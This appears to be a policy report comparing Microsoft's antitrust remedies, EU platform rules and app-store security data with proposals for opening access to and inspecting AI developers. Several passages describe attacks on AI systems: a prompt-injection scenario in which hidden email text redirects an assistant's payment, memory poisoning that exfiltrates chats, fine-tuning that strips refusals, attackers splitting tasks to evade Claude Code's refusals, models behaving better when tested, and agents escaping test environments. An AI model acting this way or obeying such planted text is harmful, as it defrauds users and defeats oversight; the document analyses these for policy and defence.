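Section III.J of the 2002 judgments, as worded in the US Department of Justice's *Third Revised Proposed Final Judgment*, let Microsoft withhold parts of an interface or protocol if disclosing them would compromise the security of "a particular installation or group of installations" of certain systems. These were anti-piracy, antivirus, software licensing, encryption, authentication and digital rights management (copy protection for music and films) systems. Microsoft could also withhold anything a government agency lawfully told it not to disclose.

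Microsoft could also require licensees of security-related interfaces to have no history of software piracy or wilful infringement. They could be required to have a "reasonable business need" tied to a planned or existing product, and to meet Microsoft's objective standards for showing that their business was authentic and viable. Microsoft could make them pay for an outside tester, which it had approved, to check their programs.

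The Justice Department said the exception was narrow, covering only specific items such as actual keys and authorisation tokens, the secret codes that prove a user's or a program's identity (The Register, 2001). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported the government's case, disagreed, noting that the clause listed keys and tokens as examples "without limitation" and let Microsoft withhold whole "portions or layers" of protocols. One missing piece could prevent two programs from communicating, which would make the rest of the protocol useless.

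The association expected Microsoft to hide its additions to Kerberos, the copy protection in Windows Media Player and the workings of Passport, its universal log-in service. It thought the viability test could have excluded Netscape in 1995, as well as free software projects that had no profits to show. Even if Microsoft eventually lost a dispute over a refusal, the refusal would delay a competitor while the market moved on. eWeek's *Microsoft Gets Away With One* included the challenge "Find me an API that has no connection with any of these functions".

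eWeek's *Error in MS Protocol Could Compromise Security* reports that Jim Allchin, the executive in charge of Windows, testified at a hearing in 2002 that Microsoft had already identified one protocol and two APIs to withhold. The protocol belonged to Message Queuing, which passes messages between programs, and it contained a coding mistake that attackers could use. Allchin did not know how many more there would be, but expected them to include APIs for anti-piracy and digital rights management. He disagreed with Roger Needham, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge and had said in a deposition that the company needed to protect only cryptographic keys and their locations.

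Computerworld New Zealand reported that he also made two concessions. Microsoft would have to prove that a disclosure would compromise security, and it would not use the exception to hide its Kerberos extensions, which had been the critics' best example.

The Message Queuing flaw is a good reason to delay disclosure until customers have the repair, but a poor reason to withhold the protocol permanently, since attackers can work it out by studying network traffic, just as Samba's volunteers did. Secrecy about copy protection, by contrast, mostly protects Microsoft's revenue and the film studios' rights, and does little for the person using the computer.

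Judge Kollar-Kotelly approved the exception, reading it to cover only disclosures that would compromise security, not ones that might. The later record shows little sign of the abuse critics feared. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2004) criticised a licence about 50 pages long, twice the length of Microsoft's licence for Windows Media Player 9, but did not list security secrecy among firms' reasons for declining to sign.

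This evidence is incomplete because Microsoft did not have to say what it withheld, and firms could not complain about interfaces they did not know existed. The technical monitor could have found such omissions, since its members could read the Windows source code. Page and Childers criticise almost everything else about the licensing programme but mention the security limits only in passing. Price and poor documentation seem to have kept out more competitors than III.J did.

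### The integrity test in the Digital Markets Act

The European act is stricter with the platform owner. Article 6 requires Apple and Google to let people install apps and app stores from elsewhere, but allows the companies to take measures to stop these from endangering the integrity of the device or its operating system. Each measure must be "strictly necessary and proportionate", and the company must justify it. The preamble adds that the company should show that no less restrictive means would work. A similar test applies when outside firms connect to the phone's functions, including those its virtual assistant uses.

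Scanning every app for malware is easy to justify as a safeguard, but charging a commission on a rival store's sales is not, because the commission doesn't protect anyone's device. Google's plan to make users wait 24 hours before installing an app from an unverified developer is harder to judge. The wait gives victims of telephone scams time to think, but it also delays everyone else, and a wait only for apps that ask to read text messages might protect users nearly as well.

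The wait also shows that "integrity" is a narrow term, since a scam app can persuade someone to send money without damaging the phone. The act lets the owner offer settings that help users protect themselves, but not turn them on by default. Few people change defaults, so those who most need such a setting may never turn it on.

The test leaves out the loss of content screening, as Apple's treatment of European apps shows. Apple checks every iPhone app there, whichever store carries it, for malware and for whether it works as described, a process called notarisation. In February 2025 a pornography app called Hot Tub passed these checks and appeared in AltStore's European shop. Apple, which bans such apps from its own store, said it was deeply concerned and blamed the European law. The app did not endanger the phone, but parents who had relied on Apple to keep out pornography as well as malware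 lost that protection.

### Malware and fraud outside the official stores

Most of the well-known figures come from Apple and Google. In August 2025 Google said it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from internet sources than in apps on Google Play. It announced the figure with its plan to make developers register, and did not publish enough detail for anyone to repeat the count. Its security report for 2018 gave a smaller difference, with harmful apps on 0.08% of phones that used only Google Play and 0.68% of phones that also installed apps from elsewhere.

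Google took the 2018 figures from Play Protect, the scanner built into Android. Google also keeps apps it recognises as harmful out of its store, so a low rate there partly reflects how Google measured it. People who install apps from elsewhere may also take more risks in general, such as looking for pirated games.

Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2021), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, used a more independent source, records from the security company NortonLifeLock, where two of them worked. The records covered about 12 million Android devices over four months in 2019. They counted apps that antivirus programs classed as malicious or unwanted, including those with aggressive advertising. These made up 0.6% of apps from Google Play and 3.2% of apps from other stores. But Google Play still accounted for 67% of unwanted installations, because it supplied 87% of all installations.

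These rates allow a rough estimate of the harm that opening access might do. If a tenth of the apps that people now get from Google Play came from other stores instead, the share of unwanted apps would rise from 0.6% to 0.86% (0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 3.2%), an increase of more than 40%. If the new stores kept their rate to 1%, the share would rise only to 0.64%. Most of the harm therefore depends on how well rival stores check their apps. NortonLifeLock sells protection against such apps and had data only from its customers' phones, though it had no stake in which store won.

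Apple's favourite comparison is weaker evidence. In a 2021 paper defending its App Store, Apple cited reports by Nokia, which monitors mobile networks for infected devices, to say that Android had 15 to 47 times more malware infections than the iPhone. The lower figure seems to come from Nokia's 2020 report, in which Android phones made up 26.6% of infected devices and iPhones 1.7%. Those are shares of all infections, not rates per phone. Roughly three Android phones are in use for every iPhone, so the infection rate per phone would be nearer five times as high on Android. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of outside downloads from other differences between the two systems, such as how quickly old phones get security updates.

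At the Epic trial that year, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, testified that the Mac, which accepts programs from anywhere, had an unacceptable amount of malware. Judge Gonzalez Rogers suspected that he was stretching the truth, because he had said in an earlier deposition that he had no data comparing malware on the Mac and the iPhone.

Official stores also let fraud through. In June 2021 the *Washington Post* examined the 1,000 highest-earning apps on Apple's store and found that nearly 2% were scams, which had taken an estimated $48 million from users. Most overcharged people for things like fake security scans, and such apps can pass a malware check because they contain no malware.

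The evidence, including the independent study, supports the platform owners' claim that apps from outside the main store are riskier on average. It does not show that a regulated store with its own review would be as risky as a random website, and most figures from Apple and Google do not separate the two.

### Four kinds of access to AI

With AI, the effect of opening access on safeguards depends on who runs the model afterwards. The main safeguards are monitoring how people use the model, checking who holds an account, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and being able to withdraw it.

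| Kind of access | Usage monitoring | Account checks | Refusal training | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival assistant acts across a user's apps | Split between the assistant's developer and the phone's owner | Mostly the assistant's developer | Depends on the rival's model | The user or the rival can switch it off |
| A business reaches a model through its interface | The model's developer sees the requests, but often not the person behind them | Cover the business, rarely its customers | Survives, but customised training can weaken it | Survives |
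| A user moves stored memory | Passes to the new supplier | Essential when the data leaves | Unaffected | Impossible for data already copied |
| A developer releases a model's weights | Lost | Lost, except for a download form | Easy to remove | Impossible |

When a business uses a model through an interface, most safeguards stay in place because the model remains on the developer's servers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers got past the model's refusals by posing as employees of a security firm and breaking the work into innocent-looking steps, but Anthropic's monitoring detected them and the company banned their accounts. A rule requiring Anthropic to supply everyone on equal terms would have to preserve its right to ban such users.

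Safeguards under this kind of access are weakest when developers let a business train a private copy of the model on its own examples, as some do. Qi and colleagues (2023) removed most of the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. OpenAI could still watch how people used the altered model, and could screen training examples before accepting them.

Moving stored memory is mainly a privacy risk. A thief who breaks into an account could export years of conversations about health and money in one file. Memory can also contain malicious instructions. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it send him copies of the user's later conversations. OpenAI fixed the leak. An assistant that imports memory should therefore treat it as information about the user and never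 as commands.

Releasing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a much larger step because anyone who has them can run the model privately. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained Meta's largest openly released Llama 2 chat model on a single graphics processor, with a budget under $200, until it refused only about 1% of harmful requests in their tests. Meta could not have stopped them by closing an account, and it cannot recall the copies. For this kind of access, all three premises hold unless protection comes from outside AI, such as controls on dangerous materials. Open weights also free customers from a single supplier more thoroughly than any other remedy, so the two aims are in tension.

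An order to publish model weights would go further than any of the orders against Microsoft, Apple or Google. Even the European Commission let Microsoft keep its source code secret. Publishing weights would be closer to giving away Windows than to documenting a protocol.

### An assistant that pays the wrong person

Regulators have already decided the case of rival assistants on phones. *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that books a taxi inside another company's app, though a payment is a better example of the risks.

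Suppose a woman in Lisbon asks an AI assistant made by a small developer to pay a plumber's €900 invoice that she received by email. A thief has broken into the plumber's mailbox and added hidden text to the message, instructing any AI that reads it to use a different account number. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The assistant follows the instruction, opens her banking app, enters the thief's account number and asks her to approve the payment with her fingerprint.

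| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's developer | The email and each step the model took, if the model runs on its servers; perhaps nothing if it runs on the phone | Correct the fault, or switch off payments for every user |
| Google | Which assistant opened the banking app and what it entered | Refuse certification to an assistant that fails the published standards |
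| The bank | A payment to a new payee from the customer's usual phone | Warn her, delay the payment or block it |
| The user | The approval screen | Refuse, or remove the assistant's permissions |

No single company sees both the email and the payment in this attack. Google would have seen both if its own assistant had made the mistake, so opening the phone does weaken safeguards here. Small developers are also less likely to notice a pattern. If such an attack reached one user in 10,000 each month, a developer with 20,000 users would have two cases and might think them unrelated, while one with 100 million users would have 10,000.

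The bank's protection does not depend on Google. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a customer approves a transfer. In this case the plumber's name would not match, and the bank would warn the customer. But an assistant that operates the screen might dismiss the warning before she saw it, so banks and phone makers need a way to ensure that a person sees such warnings.

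Responsibility for the loss is unclear. European banks must normally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, but this woman gave her fingerprint. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member countries must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defect. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses like this one. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI. She could sue the assistant's developer under Portuguese contract law, but a lawsuit would be slow and expensive for €900, and a small developer may have no money. Google would argue, with some justification, that it should not pay for the mistakes of a rival it had to admit.

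### Rules that keep both aims

Accredited access, as used in European banking, is the most developed answer. Since 2018, banks there have had to let outside firms read accounts or start payments when the customer agrees. A national regulator must first authorise or register the firm, which must carry insurance or a similar guarantee and identify itself to the bank with a digital certificate. A bank can block a firm it suspects of fraud but must report the decision to the regulator. If a firm starts a payment the customer never authorised, the bank refunds the customer, then recovers the money from the firm if the firm was at fault.

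Applying this to assistants would fix two weaknesses in the Android order. A regulator would decide who qualifies, rather than Google or an assessor it approves judging Google's competitors. Insurance would also be there to pay the woman in Lisbon, provided the rules covered payments that a deceived assistant had led her to approve. III.J's requirements for a clean record, a stated purpose and outside testing would carry over well. Its business viability test would not, because it excluded the newcomers the remedy was meant to help. The price of insurance could also exclude newcomers if regulators set the required cover too high.

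Applying the same security rules to the owner's own products is a simpler check on pretexts. If Google requires a rival assistant to get the user's confirmation before sending money, Gemini must do so too. A rule meant only to hinder competitors would then also inconvenience Google's own customers. This works less well when the owner chooses a standard that it already meets. If Google based a security test on Gemini's design, Gemini would pass immediately, while a rival might need six months. Publishing drafts early, as the Commission requires for the Android standards, reduces that advantage but doesn't remove it.

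Logs would help with the split view. Every action an assistant takes in another app has to pass through the operating system, which could record the time, the assistant, the app and the permission used. This would work even if the model ran on the phone and its developer saw nothing. In the Lisbon case, the log would show that the assistant entered an account number the user had never typed, which she, her bank and a court would need to know.

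A full record of what someone does through an assistant can reveal almost as much as a diary, so it should be stored on the phone and shared only when the user or a court agrees. Regulators looking for patterns could instead use incident counts for each assistant, including Gemini. Those counts would also give them safety figures on outside assistants from a source other than Google.

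## Inspection inside the company

Figures that a company reports about itself, such as incident counts for an AI assistant, are of little use unless someone can check them. The European Commission missed the disappearance of Microsoft's browser choice screen because it relied on the company's own reports. The American settlement put a Technical Committee of three software experts on Microsoft's campus. For about eight years they could read the company's source code, question its staff and test its work. The Justice Department later called this arrangement unique in a statement quoted in International Business Times' *U.S. antitrust saga for Microsoft expires today*.

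### Three experts in Redmond

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) set the rules for choosing the three members of the Technical Committee. The plaintiffs picked one member, Microsoft picked another, and those two picked the third. Each side could object to the other's choice only if the person lacked the qualifications or had a conflict of interest. Microsoft's *U.S. Antitrust Case*, an online archive, shows that the government first put forward Harry Saal and Franklin Fite, and that Edward Stritter followed in January 2003. Members could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year, and could not work for either for two years after leaving.

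Microsoft paid the members and their staff, and paid for a permanent office at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. These payments gave it little control, because the plaintiffs approved the terms. If Microsoft thought a bill was too high, it had to prove that to the judge.

The committee could interview any employee, copy any document, use any system that Microsoft's staff could use, and order staff to compile reports. It could study the Windows source code under a confidentiality agreement. It also took complaints from other companies and could keep their names secret. It reported to the plaintiffs in writing every six months and had to tell them immediately if it suspected a breach.

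Committee members could not speak publicly about their work, and nobody could call them to testify or use their findings as evidence in an enforcement proceeding. To bring a breach before the judge, the plaintiffs had to collect the evidence again, using their own right to read Microsoft's code and question its staff. The committee could still tell them where to look. The ban on using its findings as evidence probably made engineers more willing to talk.

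Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly left the committee out of the judgment for the states that refused to settle because they strongly disliked the idea. Those states hired their own expert, Craig Hunt, who worked so closely with the settlement's committee that the court came to treat the two as one.

### Building programs from the documentation

The committee's largest task was to check the documentation for the protocols that Microsoft had to license to makers of rival servers. It tested the documentation by trying to use it, because reading the thousands of pages would not show whether an outsider could.

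The inspection began with a 40-page standard, finished in 2004, that described what the documentation had to contain. Under a plan in a January 2005 US Department of Justice report, the committee then hired up to twenty more engineers to write a prototype for each task the protocols performed. An engineer took Microsoft's description of a protocol, such as one for file sharing, and tried to write a small program from it. The program did not have to be good enough to sell, and the committee never released it. If the engineer got stuck or found a mistake, the committee filed a fault report, and Microsoft had 7, 17 or 32 days to answer, depending on the fault's severity. Microsoft corrected the text, and the engineer tried again.

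These faults were places where the protocol descriptions were wrong, unclear or incomplete. They were not bugs in Windows, since the protocols already worked in Microsoft's own products. The faults varied greatly in size, and Page and Childers note that a report could concern something as small as a spelling mistake.

Microsoft was meanwhile building a second check, a set of tools to compare the documentation with real network traffic. It let the project grow too ambitious, and in October 2005 it admitted that it "did not fully appreciate the scale, complexity, cost, and duration" of the work. The committee also found that the traffic recorded in Microsoft's test laboratories used only a small part of the protocols, so even a perfect comparison would have left most of the protocols unchecked.

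By February 2006 Microsoft had resolved only about 300 of more than 1,000 faults. The two sides then agreed on a 60-day limit for the 71 faults that were holding up the engineers. According to the US Department of Justice, the committee tested Microsoft's first 58 repairs and found that only five fully solved the problem. Microsoft assigned senior engineers to the repairs, and the success rate rose to about 35% for the next 17 repairs and 66% for the 37 after that.

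By then Robert Muglia, the senior vice president in charge of Microsoft's server business, had concluded that fixing faults one at a time would not produce usable documents, and Microsoft agreed to rewrite much of the text. The plaintiffs thought Muglia so important to the project that they had the judge name him in the order to prevent Microsoft from moving him to other work.

The committee also examined products before Microsoft released them. It tested early versions of Windows Vista, and the plaintiffs used its findings to get Microsoft to change how Vista handled default programs. The committee also gave makers of rival browsers and media players a tool for checking that their software worked with Vista. Months before the public saw a test version of Internet Explorer 7, the plaintiffs studied its search box, and they later decided that it preserved users' existing choices.

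Outside complaints would have revealed much less. Between October 2005 and May 2006 the Justice Department received 21 complaints about Microsoft's compliance, and only one had substance. Kollar-Kotelly (2008), in *New York v. Microsoft Corp*, found that the plaintiffs, through the committee, had identified most of the documentation problems, and that Microsoft had not brought them to her attention. Microsoft may not have known about all of them, since its own audit in 2007 found protocols it had overlooked. Two consulting firms then had to check the audit.

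### How five years became eight and a half

The judgments were due to expire in November 2007. In September 2006 Kollar-Kotelly approved an agreement to keep the protocol terms and the committee in place until November 2009. The plaintiffs also gained the right to ask for three more years, and Microsoft promised not to oppose the request.

In October 2007 a group of states led by California and New York asked the judge to extend nearly all the other terms to 2012. The Justice Department opposed them. In January 2008 she granted a two-year extension so that all the terms would end together. She reasoned that the terms were meant to support one another and that the protocol licences had not yet had a fair trial. She wrote that "practically speaking, Microsoft has never complied with Section III.E", the protocol section. But she praised the company for cooperating, and she never formally found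 it in breach, because the two sides negotiated a solution to each dispute. She called the committee one of the most successful parts of the judgments.

A third extension, in April 2009, moved the expiry of the judgments to May 12, 2011, because Microsoft would not deliver the last documents until June 2009 and the committee needed time to test them. According to the status report in *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2011), 530 faults in the documents were still open two months before the new deadline, and the large number filed in December had made it impossible to meet a target set for March. The judgments nevertheless expired on time.

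### Whether the standard demanded perfection

By June 2008, about 750 Microsoft employees were involved in the documentation, which had grown to more than 25,000 pages, about five times its original length. Page and Childers (2009) argue in *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case* that the judge had set the wrong test. She required "certifiably complete, accurate, and useable" documentation, which in practice meant that the committee's engineers could find no faults in it.

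They point out that no software company works to that standard. A commercial firm decides what its customers need, sets a release date and ships a product with known defects, because at some point another month of testing costs more than it is worth. The committee's engineers had no customers or release date, and they tested every protocol, whether or not anyone wanted it. The plaintiffs decided when the documents were good enough, and Microsoft paid for the work, so the plaintiffs had little reason to stop.

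The best evidence Page and Childers offer is that licensees had identified only twelve of the 1,276 faults open in June 2008. They would have measured compliance by how well Microsoft solved problems for companies that were actually writing software. They note that the European Commission did something close to this in 2007, when it accepted documentation on which "a software development project can be based".

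The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because few firms had taken licences and fewer were selling products, so few people could report faults. Microsoft's support staff also answered most licensees' questions without recording a fault, and a developer who found the documents unusable might have given up. Judging compliance only by complaints would have rewarded Microsoft for documentation so bad that nobody tried to use it.

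A count of open faults is a poor measure of quality, because it rises when inspectors work harder. The plaintiffs warned the judge in May 2006 that the number might go up even if Microsoft was making all the progress they could hope for. A better rule would have ranked the faults by severity and let the judgments end once the serious ones were fixed.

The committee reliably found out whether Microsoft was doing what it had promised, but few developers wanted what Microsoft provided as a result.

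### The European trustee

In October 2005 the European Commission appointed a single monitoring trustee, the British computer scientist Neil Barrett, from a list of candidates Microsoft had put forward. Microsoft had to pay him and give him access to its staff, documents and source code. Barrett tested the European documentation and reported that a programming team could not have based a real project on it. His findings supported the Commission's fines.

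In 2006 he and the American committee began holding regular calls. That year the Americans adapted a European standard that he and Microsoft had agreed on, and the committee found the first two documents written to it much better than the old ones. An inspector in one jurisdiction can therefore save another a good deal of work.

The trustee's legal position was weaker than the committee's. Microsoft had consented to the American inspectors, but the Commission had imposed the trustee by decision. When the Court of First Instance upheld the disclosure order in 2007, it struck out the trustee requirement. The court held that the Commission could take advice from outside experts, but could not give them its own powers of investigation or make Microsoft pay for them. In 2009 the Commission said it no longer needed a full-time trustee and would hire technical consultants when necessary.

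### Two committees for Google

Judge Amit Mehta's search order also relies on a Technical Committee, whose members must have expertise in fields such as software engineering, information retrieval, AI, economics and privacy. They can see Google's source code and algorithms if they sign a confidentiality agreement. They cannot have worked for Google in the six months before they join the committee, and they cannot work for it for a year after they leave. These periods are about half as long as those in the Microsoft rule. Google must also appoint an internal compliance officer, as Microsoft did.

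This committee has a larger role than Microsoft's did because it also helps settle the terms on which Google shares its search data. A body that both designs and checks a remedy can delay it, as this one had by May 2026.

In *Epic v. Google*, Judge James Donato created a three-member panel that resembles a panel of arbitrators. Epic and Google each chose a member, and those two chose the third. Each company pays its own member and half the cost of the third. The panel considers technical disputes about rival app stores, and if it cannot settle one, either company can go back to the judge. The panel has no general right to search Google's files.

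When Google made rival stores hard to find, Epic's lawyer proved it in court by typing a search into Google Play. Competitors have every reason to look for that kind of obstruction, and they can do it with a phone. But nobody outside Google can tell whether a file of search data is complete, so a remedy that makes Google share that data needs an inspector with access to the systems that produce it.

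Most of what governments want to know about AI developers, like the search data, can't be seen from outside the company. A customer can see how a model answers, but not what the company's internal tests found or how fast its unreleased models are improving.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic recently gave internal data to METR, an outside nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

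This matters because a developer whose models speed up its own research could move from one level of capability to another before outsiders have time to respond. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for such acceleration. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it understated the acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. That reason may well be sincere, since every competitor would benefit from knowing what speeds up AI research. But readers have to take METR's word for the central finding, and the company under examination decided what they could read. Five days later Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

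Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can test the model through an interface or other technical means and ask for source code. The act also lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate models, which provides the kind of legal basis the court found missing in Microsoft's case.

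| | Microsoft's Technical Committee | EU trustee for Microsoft | METR at Anthropic | Commission under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the inspector | Plaintiffs and Microsoft, one each; those two chose a third | Commission, from Microsoft's list | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Commission |
| What it could examine | Any relevant document, system, employee or source code | Staff, documents and source code | What Anthropic agreed to show | Documents, information, the model and source code |
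| Who received the full findings | Plaintiffs | Commission | METR and Anthropic; the public got a redacted report | Commission |
| What could follow from a bad finding | Negotiation, a longer judgment or a court order | Daily fines | Publicity | Required changes, limits on sale or a fine |

### Finding independent inspectors and giving them access

The Microsoft arrangement would carry over to AI developers only if inspectors were independent of the company, could see what they needed and had a clear standard to test it against, and if their findings had consequences.

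METR showed its independence by publishing a finding that Anthropic's own report had missed, but that independence is unprotected. Anthropic can refuse the next request for access, which gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Microsoft, by contrast, could not dismiss the committee. It could replace its own choice of member when his term ended, but not the plaintiffs' choice.

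The employment rules would be harder to copy. Most people who understand the newest models well enough to inspect them work, or could work, for a few developers. A two-year ban on working for any of them afterwards would cost a specialist a lot of money, so a government would have to pay well or accept a shorter ban. The fees need not compromise the inspectors, since Microsoft paid for its own inspectors for years without controlling them.

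Inspectors would need wider access than they had at Microsoft. An engineer can work out what a program will do by reading its source code, but can learn almost nothing by reading the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, so inspectors have to run it. They would want versions of the model without the usual refusals, to see what it can do, as well as training records, internal test results and logs of what AI agents do inside the company. They would also need a lot of computing power, which in practice the developer would have to provide.

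The committee's confidentiality rules offer a way around the redactions. The committee also kept everything it learned secret, but its reports went to government lawyers, who could go to the judge. The public got summaries in status reports filed every few months. If Anthropic had to show METR's full report to a regulator bound to secrecy, Anthropic could still keep the details from competitors.

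### No program to build

It is harder to decide what a developer has to achieve. The committee had a clear test. A part of the documentation was good enough if an engineer could write a working program from it. If the program failed, the engineer could point to the sentence that caused the failure, and both sides could see whether a correction fixed it. Even so, they argued for years about how many small faults were acceptable.

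No equally clear test shows that a model is safe. Inspectors can look for failures, and a failure they find can be as specific as a fault in a document. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent, they can record the request, ask the developer to fix the problem and try again. Finding nothing is much less informative. If n independent tests produce no failure, the inspector can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about

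3 ÷ n

A model that passes 10,000 tests of a certain kind without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At a million such requests a day, that would mean up to 300 failures a day. The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. People who want to misuse a model will look for requests that the inspectors did not think of, and some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave better during tests.

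Inspectors would do better to check the company's claims. If a developer says that it tested a model for certain dangers before release, that it records what its internal agents do, or that its research is speeding up by a certain amount, an inspector with access to the records can find out whether that is true. METR did this with the August risk report, and the committee did something similar with Microsoft's documentation, which was also a set of claims, in that case about how its software worked. The weakness of this approach is that a developer can pass inspection by claiming little. Someone other than the inspectors would have to decide what developers must claim, which was not the committee's job.

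### Making the findings count

The committee could not order Microsoft to do anything, so its influence came from the people who read its reports. The plaintiffs could ask for an extension or a court order, and Microsoft had to explain itself to the judge every few months. Microsoft also had a small financial incentive to fix serious faults in the documents, because it had agreed not to collect royalties on the protocols until the plaintiffs judged the documents substantially complete.

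METR can only publish its findings. Publication may have had some effect at Anthropic, but a company that cared less about its reputation could ignore the report or decline to take part. The European Commission has more power than the committee's plaintiffs had. It can require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw its model, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million.

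The Commission's rights of access are narrower than the committee's in one respect. The provisions on evaluating models mention documents, information and the model itself, but not staff interviews or an office on the premises. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the act therefore does not cover incidents during testing.

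The limits of the exemption may soon become clearer. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly this month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. METR's main finding also concerned events inside a company. A regulator that can inspect only released models might learn of such events only later.

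### Whether inspection needs an antitrust case

Microsoft accepted inspectors because it had lost a lawsuit and had recently faced a break-up. The bargaining power this gave the government is the best argument for waiting for a case. But the route is slow. The conduct at issue began in the mid-1990s, and the committee did not start work until the winter of 2002–2003. It also requires a dominant company that has broken competition law. No court has found that an AI developer has abused a dominant position in AI, and a small developer can build a dangerous model.

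An antitrust inspector would also not be looking for safety problems. The committee's powers covered compliance with the judgment, so it examined defaults, interfaces and contracts. If Mehta's committee found a safety problem in Gemini while checking Google's distribution deals, investigating it would not be part of the committee's job. Extending a competition order to cover safety would invite the objection Page and Childers made to the protocol licences, that the remedy has little to do with the offence.

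Regulators in other industries place inspectors inside companies without suing them first. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and federal bank examiners work inside the largest American banks. The companies pay for this through fees, and regulators don't have to prove wrongdoing because the law makes inspection a condition of doing business.

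American lawmakers have been reluctant to do the same for AI. A California bill in 2024 would have made the largest developers hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. The law the state passed in 2025 requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an audit.

A statute could borrow most of the 2002 clauses: shared selection, a paid office, access to staff and records, secrecy, and reports to someone with the power to act. The Technical Committee also benefited from a judge who kept asking for progress and could extend the inspection when the company fell behind. Under a statute, a regulator would have to do the judge's job, and it would need enough engineers of its own to understand the reports.

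## Whether more competition makes AI developers easier to supervise

The inspectors overseeing Microsoft had one company to watch and a judge's backing. Lock-in remedies for AI would aim to create a market with several developers, whose customers could switch. People who worry about AI safety disagree about whether such a market would be easier to supervise. Some think a dominant developer would be too powerful to restrain, while others expect several developers to race each other and cut corners. Both sides can find some evidence in what happened in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

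### The June 2026 order

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for defending computer networks. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computing power to it, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Forrester's *Total Recall* cites security specialist Katie Moussouris, who said Fable's safeguards blocked a request to review code for security problems but allowed a request to fix the code.

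David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to repair the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone.

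Sacks described the flaw as a route to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, they found the same software flaws. Anthropic had reason to play the problem down, but anyone with access to those models could check the claim. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more requests that are harmless.

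The letter's legal basis was doubtful. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users receive its answers, not the model itself, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of the technology is a considerable stretch. Although the letter covered foreigners from every country, it also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China.

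Ten days before the letter, the president had signed an executive order creating a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced models. Just Security pointed out that he could not lawfully have imposed a licence by executive order without a statute behind him. OpenAI nevertheless limited the first release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, calls the result voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In an October article for the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, Conner (2026) lists among the unknowns which models the framework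 covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The argument that competition helps

This argument for lock-in remedies has four premises. If they all hold, remedies that help customers leave also improve oversight.

1. A dominant developer can withhold information from the people supervising it.

More competition can make AI developers easier to supervise, but it doesn't always. The 13 companies in the transparency index compete hard, yet their average score fell. Competition also gives companies a reason to keep secrets. Anthropic, for example, redacted the METR report to avoid helping competitors.

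Concentration makes some scrutiny harder. Marciniak notes that universities without large computing budgets cannot reproduce or challenge claims about the newest models, and that many depend on cloud credits from the companies they would be examining. An employer that uses a proprietary system may be unable to show a regulator how it works. A remedy that makes it easier to switch systems would let the employer choose a more open supplier but would do little for universities.

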